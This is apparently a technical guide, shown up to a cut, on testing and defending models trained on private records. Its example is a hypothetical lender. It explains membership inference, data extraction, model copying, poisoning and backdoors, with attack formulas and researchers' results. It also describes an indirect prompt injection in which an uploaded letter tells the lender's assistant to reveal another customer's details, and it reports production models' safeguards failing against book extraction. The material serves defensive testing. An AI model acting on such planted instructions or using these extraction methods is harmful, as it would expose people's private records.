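# Defending AI models trained on sensitive data against malicious inputs and data extraction

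## What attackers can do to a model trained on private records

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit a machine-learning model's dependence on data, and of defences against them. It matters most to organisations that train models on sensitive data, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and AI companies. Sensitive data are personal or proprietary records that the owner may use for training but must not disclose. An outsider can feed a model trained on these records inputs that cause it to give wrong answers. They can also study its answers to learn about the people in the records or to build a copy of the model.

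Security engineers and machine-learning researchers have tended to use different words for the same attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary. It classifies an attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive models, which assign a label or number to a case, separately from generative models, which produce text or images.

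A hypothetical lender has two models, one predictive and one generative. It trained the predictive model on the records of 10,000 past customers, each with about thirty fields (such as income, employer, postcode and earlier arrears) and a label, repaid or defaulted. When someone applies for a loan, the lender adds fields from a credit-data vendor to the applicant's form, and the model estimates the probability of default. The lender compares that probability with a cutoff to make its decision. The generative model is an assistant that answers customers online. The lender built it by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further, on years of customers' letters. People write to lenders when things go wrong, so many of the letters describe illnesses, divorces and lost jobs.

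### How training leaves traces of single records

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. For the default model a common choice is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a customer repaid and the model had given repayment a probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.03. At 0.80 it would be 0.22. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn fields into a probability, so that the loss over all 10,000 records falls. The usual method goes in small steps:

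$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda \, \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $B$ for a batch of records, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for one customer's fields and outcome, and $\lambda$ for the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast that customer's loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. With batches of 100, one pass through the lender's records takes 100 steps. Each record contributes a hundredth of one step per pass, so after fifty passes it has contributed to fifty steps.

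Most customers' gradients leave nothing personal in the model, because hundreds of similar customers produce similar gradients. A self-employed diver with three earlier loans and a foreign address is an exception. The model predicts her badly at first, so her loss is high and her gradient is large, and no other customer's gradient cancels or duplicates it. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, makes the same point about under-represented groups, whose higher losses give them more influence on ordinary training.

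Better training practice may not remove this. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a learning algorithm has to memorise training labels to get close to the best achievable error on new cases. They also cite two prediction tasks that Brown and colleagues constructed, in which high accuracy requires memorisation. How far these results apply to the lender depends on its model. A scorecard with thirty coefficients can store little information about 10,000 people, but a large neural network can store a lot.

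The assistant has plenty too, and it is trained to predict the next word of a letter. A low loss on a letter means the model gives high probability to that letter's exact words. For this kind of model, fitting a letter well is nearly the same as being able to write it out.

Attackers work with the same loss. Someone who wants to change a decision leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a different input, a problem that Cresswell writes (in slightly different symbols) as

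$$x^{\dagger} = \underset{\|x - x_i\| \le r}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; L(\theta; x, y_i)$$

where $r$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For a borrower who is going to default, a higher loss on the true outcome simply means a lower predicted risk. Someone who wants to know whether a customer was in the training data changes nothing and reads off the loss. In the cheapest version, which Vassilev and colleagues trace to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker calls a record a member if its loss falls below the average loss on training records. This is crude. A loss of 0.03 may mean that the diver's record was in the training data, or that some stranger with a steady job and no debts is an easy case.

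### The attacks by aim, moment and access

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers to queries, while one with white-box access also sees the parameters and can compute gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge to include the training data, but for membership inference they mean only the architecture and parameters. The narrower definition makes sense because an attacker who already has the training data doesn't need to infer which records are in it. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. They may know which fields the model uses or have data similar to the training data.

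| Aim | Attack | Moment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a decision | Evasion: changing an input to the finished model so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. The changed input is an adversarial example. | Use | Black-box is enough; white-box makes the search easier |
| Change a decision | Poisoning: planting or altering training records so that the trained model misbehaves or leaks more. A backdoor is a poisoned response to one particular trigger. | Training; a backdoor also needs the trigger at use | Control of some training records; black-box and white-box versions exist |
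| Learn about a record | Membership inference: deciding from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | Use | Mostly black-box; white-box versions exist |
| Learn about a record | Attribute inference: working out a hidden field of a training record | Use | Black-box or white-box, plus knowledge of the record's other fields |
| Learn about the records as a group | Property inference: estimating, say, what share of the customers has some sensitive trait | Use | Black-box or white-box |
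| Recover text or other content | Data extraction: recovering the content of training records from a model's outputs. NIST's terms are "data reconstruction" for predictive models and "training data extraction" for generative ones. | Use | Black-box for language models; researchers have also rebuilt records from the parameters of some neural classifiers |
| Recover text or other content | Indirect prompt injection: hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read | Use | Black-box, plus control of the document |
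| Copy the model | Model extraction: building a working copy from the model's answers to queries | Use | Black-box |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If the lender's assistant can open customers' files, an attacker might upload a letter containing an instruction to put another customer's details in the reply. No training record leaks, so a test for memorised letters would not detect the problem. Mireshghallah and Li argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have neglected such routes. They distinguish five kinds of privacy incident in language-model systems, including leaks from the conversation or from retrieved documents, and the inference of personal traits from harmless-looking text. They found that 92% of 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 dealt with memorised training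 data or with cryptographic protection of chats. This figure doesn't measure how much harm each kind of incident causes, but it does mean that the lender will find far more published tests for leaks of memorised data than for other leaks.

### Who would attack the lender

Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by capability and not by occupation, so the five that follow belong to the invented example.

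A loan applicant sees one decision, perhaps with reasons, and can change what she puts on the form. Evasion methods that rely only on the final decision work by repeated trial, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A laboratory can easily run that many, but someone seeking one loan in her own name can't, and she is more likely to overstate her income.

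NIST's examples from the field support this. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images instead of computing an optimal change. Because the researchers looked only at uncertain cases, they would have missed attacks that fooled the detector outright, and those may have been cleverer. Still, a lender that tests only mathematically optimal changes will miss many of the attacks people actually try.

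A fraud ring can make many queries because it has many identities, and it can wait. The lender writes the label on each training record, but the borrower determines that label by repaying or defaulting. A ring can repay forty small loans taken out under one invented employer's name, which adds forty good labels for that employer to the training data, and then borrow heavily after the next retraining. The documented poisoning cases in Vassilev and colleagues all involve systems that kept updating on fresh input, such as Gmail's spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails. Poisoning is slower and harder when the lender retrains the model once a year on checked records.

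A competitor can copy a lender's model by sending made-up applications through a price-comparison site and training its own model on the answers. With full white-box access to the copy, it can search for adversarial examples and try them on the original, where they often work too. The competitor is also a gray-box attacker because it has data on its own borrowers that is much like the lender's, and some of the stronger membership attacks need such data.

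Membership inference is worth the effort for a contractor who maintains the scoring server and can copy the model file but not the training records. An insider with access to the training table can read the records directly and doesn't need such attacks.

The data vendor is an easily overlooked party that could mount a backdoor attack. Such attacks ordinarily require control over data both during training and when the model is used. Few outsiders have both, but the vendor does by contract, because it supplies the same fields for training and for each new applicant. The supplier of the ready-made language model is in a similar position, since researchers have shown that a backdoor in such a model can survive a customer's fine-tuning.

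### Why the tests need the secret records

A tester needs both records the model was trained on and comparable records it wasn't trained on to measure whether an attacker can tell them apart. Some attacks also train imitations of the model, called shadow models, which requires many records of the same kind. Adversarial training, in which the owner trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, starts from real records with their correct outcomes. Each test or repair therefore exposes sensitive data to another person or program, and a lender that refuses all such access cannot find out what its models leak.

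Weaknesses can't be fixed one at a time, because fixing one can make another worse. Cresswell collects results showing that limiting what a model retains about individuals during training can make the model easier to fool, and that training it against manipulated inputs can help attackers identify people whose records were in the training data.

### The lender's written threat model

Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because the answer depends on the application. The lender has to decide this itself and write it down before anyone runs a test, or almost any result can be judged good. Its threat model might read as follows, with limits set by its own judgement.

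1. Assets. The 10,000 loan records, including the bare fact that a person is among them; the letters; the parameters of both models; the correctness of loan decisions.
2. What outsiders see. Applicants and comparison sites receive approve, decline or refer, with reasons, and never the probability. The assistant returns text without word probabilities.
3. Applicant. Wants approval. Can change stated income, employer, loan amount, term and purpose, but not date of birth or credit history. Makes at most three applications a year.
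4. Fraud ring. Wants many approvals. Controls up to 300 identities and can place up to 50 repaid loans, 0.5% of the training records, before a retraining.
5. Competitor. Wants a copy of the default model and the names of good customers. Can send 20,000 made-up applications and holds similar records of its own.
6. Insider. Wants to learn about customers. Holds both model files and no training records.
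7. Data vendor. Could alter the arrears field for anyone, in training and in live use.
8. Users of the assistant. Can type anything and upload any document. The lender treats every document the assistant reads as possibly hostile.
9. Knowledge. Testers assume that the attacker knows the fields, the type of model and the defences. They run white-box tests even where the real attacker has black-box access, to learn the worst case.
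10. Failure of the default model. A feasible attack, meaning a valid application that changes only the fields in line 3, turns more than 1 in 100 correct declines into approvals. Or a membership attack that wrongly names 1 outsider in 1,000 identifies more than 1 member in 100, ten times what guessing would achieve. Or a copy agrees with the original on more than 95% of new applications.
11. Failure of the assistant. It gives one customer any name, account number or recognisable passage from another customer's letters or file.
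12. Testers. Named staff work on the lender's own machines, and only totals leave the room.
13. Exclusions. Break-ins, stolen laptops and attempts to flood the service belong to the ordinary security team.
14. Revision. The head of model risk reviews every line after each retraining, each change of data supplier and each newly published attack that fits lines 3 to 8.

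## Testing whether a person's record can be recognised in the model

A lender can run membership inference on its own model before an outsider does. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game for two players. The first trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The second receives that record with its true outcome, queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. The lender plays both parts, so it can check every guess.

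The second player already knows everything in the record, so a correct guess reveals only that the lender trained on it. But harder attacks build on this one, known as membership inference. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls it the most general form of data leakage, and counts recovering a hidden field or a whole record as stronger attacks.

### Shadow models

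The simple loss attack confuses training records with records that are easy to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses several shadow models, which the attacker trains on records similar to the target's. He queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of others, and labels the answers "in" or "out", since he knows which records went into each model. He then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of answers apart and applies it to the target's answers.

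The attack's success depends heavily on the task. Against a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 types, 93.5% of the records it identified as training data really were, where guessing would give 50%. With the same shopping data and only two types, the figure was 50.5%. It was 50.3% for a model that predicted from census fields whether someone earned over $50,000. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on the income model because the model was hardly overfitted (it did about as well on new records as on its training records) and because a yes-or-no model gives the attacker only one number to work with.

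The lender's default model is also a yes-or-no model trained on 10,000 records, so the income result is encouraging. But 50.3% is an average over everyone, so it doesn't rule out an attack that is right about a handful of people and no better than guessing on the rest.

Withholding the probability weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Shokri and colleagues' shopping model returned only its top label, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, and on hospital records it fell from 83% to 73%. They also showed that an attacker doesn't need real records and can instead alter invented ones until the target model is confident about them. Each invented record took about 156 queries, so the competitor in the lender's threat model could make fewer than 130 with its 20,000 applications. However, it has records of its own borrowers and would use those instead.

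### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues also used shadow models, but they looked at one record at a time, comparing how confident models are when trained with it and when trained without it. The attack has four steps.

1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the available records. Every record is then in about half of the training sets.
2. For one record, collect the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the true outcome, and convert it to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
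3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that had the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Query the target model, convert its probability to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

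where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. The attacker calls the record a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false accusations. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test finds more members at the same false-positive rate than a ratio of this kind, provided the two distributions are right. Here they are estimates.

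If the lender's model gives the self-employed diver, who repaid, a repayment probability of 0.97, her $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ is about 3.48. Shadow models trained without her record average 1.0 on this scale (a probability of 0.73), and those trained with it average 3.2 (0.96), both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Her ratio is more than 100. A salaried clerk with no debts also gets 0.97, but shadow models average 3.4 without his record and 3.5 with it, both with a standard deviation of 0.4, so his ratio is about 1. The loss attack can't distinguish them because their losses are identical.

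The method takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests and found that the attack deteriorates quickly below 64. But the same shadow models can be used to test every record, and a loan-default model trained on 10,000 records is small, so the lender can train 256 of them, though not 256 copies of its language-model assistant. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record and estimates how often they would be as confident about it as the target model is. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

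*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) reviews other shortcuts. One uses held-out records to predict how confident the model ought to be about each person, without any shadow models. It may do badly where few comparable records exist, which is often where the risk is greatest, so a tester who used it could miss the diver.

### Why average accuracy misleads

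Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time over equal numbers of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right about 48% of the time, worse than chance. Nearly all its advantage over chance came from recognising images that the model had not trained on.

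Two hypothetical attacks target a list of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom are in the lender's training data. An attack's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members it names and the share of non-members it does not name.

| | Careful attack: 5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Crude attack: 60% of members at a 40% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Members named | 500 | 6,000 |
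| Others named | 90 | 36,000 |
| Share of those named who are members | 85% | 14% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52% | 60% |

The crude attack has the higher accuracy but is almost worthless, since names picked at random would be right 10% of the time. The careful attack produces names reliable enough to act on. It also identifies five times as many members as the lender's limit allows, which is 1 in 100 at that false-positive rate.

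The 85% depends on the share of members on the list as well as on the attack. If the same 10,000 members are on a list of a million people, the careful attack still flags 500 of them but also flags 990 non-members, so only 34% of the people it flags are members. This is why Carlini and colleagues prefer the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which doesn't change with the share of members on the list.

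Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 records that were not used in training, a rate of 0.1% means one false positive, and a second would double the rate. The lender needs several thousand such records, comparable to the ones it trained on.

### Evidence from models of tables

Most of this research used images. The closest evidence for an ordinary credit model comes from Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort people into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf one prediction. If a leaf holds a single borrower, the tree has more or less stored her outcome. Preen and Smith ran the likelihood-ratio attack on single trees and two kinds of tree ensemble, over about 73,600 combinations of dataset, method and settings. The six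 datasets were mostly medical, and every task had a yes-or-no answer.

The riskiest settings were the ones that let a model fit small groups: deep trees, few records per leaf and, in ensembles, many trees. Simple rules learned from one hospital dataset picked out the riskiest fifth of settings on the other five datasets with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the method. Avoiding those settings usually cost little. For random forests on one dataset it lowered the best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

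Preen and Smith also checked the finished trees for leaves with too few people and for predictions made with complete certainty. Models with these faults almost always leaked. But many models without them leaked too, so the lender can use these checks to reject a model but not to approve one.

Preen and Smith's results at low false-positive rates are weak. Only 451 of the combinations gave a statistically significant result at a false-positive rate of 0.01, and 97 at 0.001. At the 95% confidence level they used, chance alone could produce up to 3,680 significant results. These results don't show that the other models were safe, because three of the datasets held fewer than 2,000 patients, too few to measure rates this low. When they compared the attack's most and least confident guesses, the difference was usually significant.

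Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, keep the private records in their input. They are trained in advance on many tables. A lender using one supplies past customers and their outcomes as context, followed by the new applicant. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a person was in the context, even though the model is not trained further. Instead of shadow models, they used 128 shadow contexts, half of which included the person, and they considered four attackers.

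| What the attacker sees | Can he add records to the context? | AUC | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Decisions only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The planted records are copies of the target's own record with the wrong outcome. If the target's true record is also in the context, it counteracts the copies; otherwise, the model soon gives the wrong answer. On German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records, twenty false copies raised the share of members identified from 4.7% to 99.8%. On a set of blood donors, they raised it only from 1.1% to 15%.

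*TabPATE* gives inconsistent figures for the attacker who sees probabilities but plants no records. His average success is 9.9% in two places and 17.3% in another, and his success on German Credit is both 4.7% and 10.9%. The 17.3% comes largely from a dataset of vehicles, where his success was 64.3%. Without that dataset, the average is 5.6%. These discrepancies don't affect the finding that planting records makes the attack far stronger, which holds on all five datasets once the attacker plants twenty copies.

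A fraud ring would struggle to plant mislabelled copies of a person's record at the lender. It can produce false outcomes by defaulting, but it can't easily copy another person's date of birth and credit history. The data vendor could come closer, because it supplies those fields. Either attacker would need to know the target's record in advance.

Wahdany and colleagues' defence, also called TabPATE, replaces the private context with an artificial one. It splits the real records into separate groups and gives each group to its own copy of the model, called a teacher. It invents applicants from the permitted range of each field, has the teachers vote on their outcomes, and adds random noise to the vote. If the teachers agree strongly enough, the invented applicant and the noisy outcome go into a new context, which the lender then uses instead of the real records. Each real person can influence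 only one teacher's vote, so the method has a differential privacy guarantee, which limits how well any membership attack can do.

On German Credit, the defence brought the likelihood-ratio attack close to guessing but seriously damaged the model. At an epsilon of 10, a fairly loose guarantee, balanced accuracy at predicting credit risk fell from 67.2% to 56.5%, and guessing would score 50%. *TabPATE* reports a milder average drop across five datasets, from 76.7% to 71.2%, but its own results for those datasets at that epsilon average only 64.5%. A lender should go by the German Credit figure, because that dataset is closest to its own problem.

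### Whose records are exposed

Two attacks with the same average accuracy can cause very different amounts of harm. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Only the first breaches anyone's privacy, so a tester has to check individual records to find the people it exposes.

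A natural score for one record is the gap between its two bell curves, which Carlini and colleagues compute as

$$d = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}} + \sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

This is 1.4 for the diver and 0.1 for the clerk. To see what affects the score, they added 1,000 unusual images at a time to a training set of 50,000. Ordinary images scored near zero, images from a slightly different source scored higher, and deliberately mislabelled images scored highest.

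Some people's loan outcomes contradict everything else in their record. A surgeon with a high income and no debts who defaulted is much like a mislabelled picture, although nobody deliberately mislabelled her record, because the model can fit her outcome only by memorising it. If the image results carry over to lending, the exposed customers will include people from small groups and people who defaulted unexpectedly, and the latter may have the most to lose.

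The tester shouldn't treat the list of exposed people from a single run as settled. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that the records identified at extremely low false-positive rates change a good deal between training runs with different random choices. Rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier, though the very top of a single ranking was still unstable. The lender should therefore repeat the test several times and rank its customers by their combined scores. The ranking is sensitive, so it stays in the testing room, and the tester reports only the share of exposed records in each group of customers, such as the self-employed or recent arrivals. The breakdown by group matters because, even if only 1% of all records are exposed, almost all of them could come from one group.

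### What membership reveals, and what statistics would reveal anyway

Shokri and colleagues point out that if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership in the training data would reveal a person's diagnosis. In lending, membership in the default model's training data shows that a person borrowed from this lender and that the loan has ended. This is a minor disclosure if the lender is a high-street bank, but it suggests past trouble with money if the lender specialises in people with bad credit. The worst case would be a model trained only on defaulters to decide whom to chase for payment, because membership would reveal that a person had defaulted.

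In attribute inference, an attacker may know the diver's job, postcode, loan and outcome but not her earlier arrears. He can query the model with each possible value for the arrears and keep the one that best fits her known outcome. If he lacks the outcome, he can try "repaid" and "defaulted" instead. Researchers use the related term "model inversion" both for inferring hidden fields from a model's output and for reconstructing what a typical member of a class looks like. Shokri and colleagues tried such a reconstruction on an image classifier and got blurs that matched no training image and at best vaguely resembled the average of a class.

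They also argue that a correct inference about someone is not necessarily a leak of her record. Suppose that divers often fall behind on loans because their work is seasonal. A good model will learn this, and anyone can then use the model to guess that a particular diver has fallen behind, whether or not she was ever a customer. Deleting her record would not prevent the guess, and any useful model will reveal patterns of this sort.

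The lender can separate the two by running the same attack on members and on similar people outside the training data:

$$\text{leak} = \Pr(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{member}) - \Pr(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{non-member})$$

If the attack guesses arrears correctly for 71% of members and 68% of non-members, training on people's records has made the attack 3 percentage points more accurate against them. People may still be upset that an attacker can guess correctly 68% of the time without their records being used in training. Training methods that protect individual records won't lower that figure. To lower it, the lender would have to give less detailed answers or stop using the arrears field.

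### Are these attacks realistic?

Jebreel and Sánchez think that earlier work made the likelihood-ratio attack look stronger than it is. Their first complaint is that the target models were overfitted. When they repeated Carlini and colleagues' set-up on a standard set of images, the model's average loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images, although its accuracy differed by only about six points. Training it with stronger versions of the usual measures against overfitting reduced the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%, and slightly raised accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other images brought that share down to 0.5%.

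Jebreel and Sánchez also object that testers usually set the attack's threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider doesn't have. They set it from shadow models instead, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate on the better-trained image model averaged 0.033%. If 1% of the population were members, on average about 67% of the people the attack identified as members would be correctly identified. That share would vary between targets with a standard deviation of 35 points, so an attacker facing one model couldn't know whether to trust the results.

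Carlini and colleagues had already tested some of the assumptions that critics question. Their attack worked equally well when the shadow models shared no records with the target. Guessing the wrong network design reduced the share of members identified only slightly, in one case from 5% to 4%. Drawing the shadow records from a different source weakened the attack, which matters for a competitor whose borrowers differ from the lender's.

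The complaint about thresholds matters less when the model's owner runs the test. The lender already knows who its members are and wants to know the worst case, while an outsider has to decide whether to trust a name the test produces. Jebreel and Sánchez say that an unreliable list doesn't remove the risk, because someone may still use it to choose whom to investigate further. The contractor with a copy of the model file can also see exact probabilities and query the model as often as he likes.

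The lender should act first on their complaint about overfitting. On the shopping records, the only table they tested, measures against overfitting cut the share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. That reduction would bring the model under the lender's limit of 1%, but the lender would still have to check who makes up the remaining 0.8%.

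## Testing whether queries can recover training text or copy the model

In a membership attack, the attacker already has a complete record. Extraction is worse, because the lender's customer-service assistant could give a stranger part of a letter he has never seen. It needs a separate test, since the texts most exposed to membership inference aren't necessarily the easiest to extract. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, cite a finding by Hayes and others that the two risks don't directly correlate. Queries can also copy the default model, which the lender counts among its assets.

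### How testers measure extraction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The tester normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token each time, so each passage yields one yes or no. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

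It undercounts. A deployed model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a passage that greedy decoding misses may still come out now and then. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B, an open model, differs slightly from the book, so the usual test records no extraction. But the exact text has a probability of 0.143, which means that the model produces it about one time in seven. A tester who already has the text can compute this probability in a single pass, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

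$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues call a passage extractable if the probability $p$ that the model produces it from a given prompt is at least 0.001. An attacker who repeats the prompt 3,000 times has at least a 95% chance of seeing such a passage at least once.

Exact matching also misses a passage that differs from the original by one comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore estimate the total probability of all continuations within five token edits of the original. They search for the most probable ones, because even two substitutions in 50 tokens allow more than a trillion variants, too many to list, and sampling would take about 100,000 outputs per passage. At each step, the search extends 20 partial continuations with the 40 most likely next tokens for each, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, they add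 up the probabilities of the continuations within five edits. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples, and it may underestimate the risk but can't overestimate it.

The search works because memorised text rarely departs from the model's most likely tokens. For 50 tokens to have a joint probability of 0.001, their probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 0.87, and at most nine of the tokens can differ from the model's first choice. The search therefore seldom drops such a sequence. For the *Gatsby* passage, it found a total probability of 0.716, five times that of the exact text.

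The choice of measure changed the results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on:

| | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test found less than a quarter of the training text that the broadest test found. The rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training. The lender should use the broadest test, because a customer whose illness is revealed in a stranger's chat is no better off if the output differs from the training text by a comma.

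### Passages the model almost remembers

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count near misses token by token. They show the model the true text up to each point in a passage and check whether its first choice for the next token is correct. The number of misses in the passage is $k$. When $k = 1$, the model predicts every token correctly except one, but greedy decoding usually diverges from the true text after that error.

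They tested Pythia 6.9B, another open model, on the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages from seven sources. It missed none of the ten tokens in 10.5% of passages and one or two in a further 19%. Code was the most exposed, with no misses in more than 40% of passages.

Their attack, membership decoding, tries to correct the slips with the help of a much smaller reference model, which has memorised less. At each step the attacker takes the target's 20 most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest score:

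$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{2\,P_{\text{target}}(v)}{1.5\,P_{\text{reference}}(v) + 0.5}$$

Suppose a customer wrote to the lender, "I fell behind because of my dialysis." After "my", the assistant gives "divorce" a probability of 0.45 and "dialysis" 0.30, while the reference model gives them 0.50 and 0.002. Greedy decoding would choose "divorce", but the attack scores "divorce" at 0.72 and "dialysis" at 1.19, so it picks the true word.

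On the 6.9B model, the attack recovered 9.1% of passages with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. It also spoiled about 13% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, because the attacker doesn't know where the misses are and applies the correction everywhere. By rough arithmetic, an attacker who ran both the attack and greedy decoding would recover about 11% of passages, up from 10.5%. The gain is small, but it means a lender can't assume a letter is safe just because the assistant gets one word wrong.

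### Separating memory from good guessing

A good model can often guess a ten-token ending, which is only seven or eight words, without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. With greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of those from the new articles, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be guesses. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap the training data.

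Chen and Shokri give rates only for training passages, so their 10.5% must include some guesses, perhaps many in computer code, which is full of stock phrases. The evidence for their attack is stronger. With 50-token endings on a smaller model, the attack still recovered 6.0% of the passages with one miss.

The 50-token standard doesn't suit some of the data a lender must protect, such as eight-digit account numbers. Length matters only because long passages are hard to guess, and random digits are hard to guess too. If the assistant correctly completes an account number that appears nowhere in the prompt, it probably didn't guess, because a random guess would be right only one time in 100 million.

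For ordinary prose the lender needs letters that the assistant has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' procedure would go as follows.

1. Before fine-tuning, set aside 999 letters at random.
2. After fine-tuning, give the assistant the opening of each one and compute the probability of its true continuation.
3. Rank the 999 probabilities. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth highest, because 1% of 999 + 1 is 10.
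4. Do the same with the training letters. Those above the threshold count as memorised.

With 999 letters, the lowest false-positive rate the lender can claim is 0.1%. The lender must also check that the letters set aside don't quote earlier correspondence, because quotations would raise the threshold and hide real leaks. A training letter below the threshold isn't necessarily safe, since a different prompt might make the model reproduce it.

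Memorised text can also be practically impossible to extract. By comparison with a newer book by the same author, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with small edits allowed. In the same experiments, the strictest threshold for calling a passage memorised was a probability of $10^{-21}$. At a thousand queries a second, producing a passage that improbable would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The lender can therefore report both the share of letters memorised and the share that an attacker could extract within a stated number of queries.

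### Safeguards on the answers

Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse some requests, and also filter their replies. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these safeguards prevent people from extracting books. In August and September 2025, they gave four production models the opening words of well-known books and compared the output with the originals, counting only near-exact matches of at least 100 words.

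Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. Most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, and the figures mostly come from the best run for each, so they can't be used to rank the four models. They also don't describe the models these companies sell now.

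The safeguards had left the text in the models' parameters, and when the safeguards failed, queries recovered almost a whole book. A lender that relies on a filter has the same weakness, but its customers' letters are harder to recover because each usually appears in the training data only once, while a famous book appears many times.

### Repetition, model size and fine-tuning

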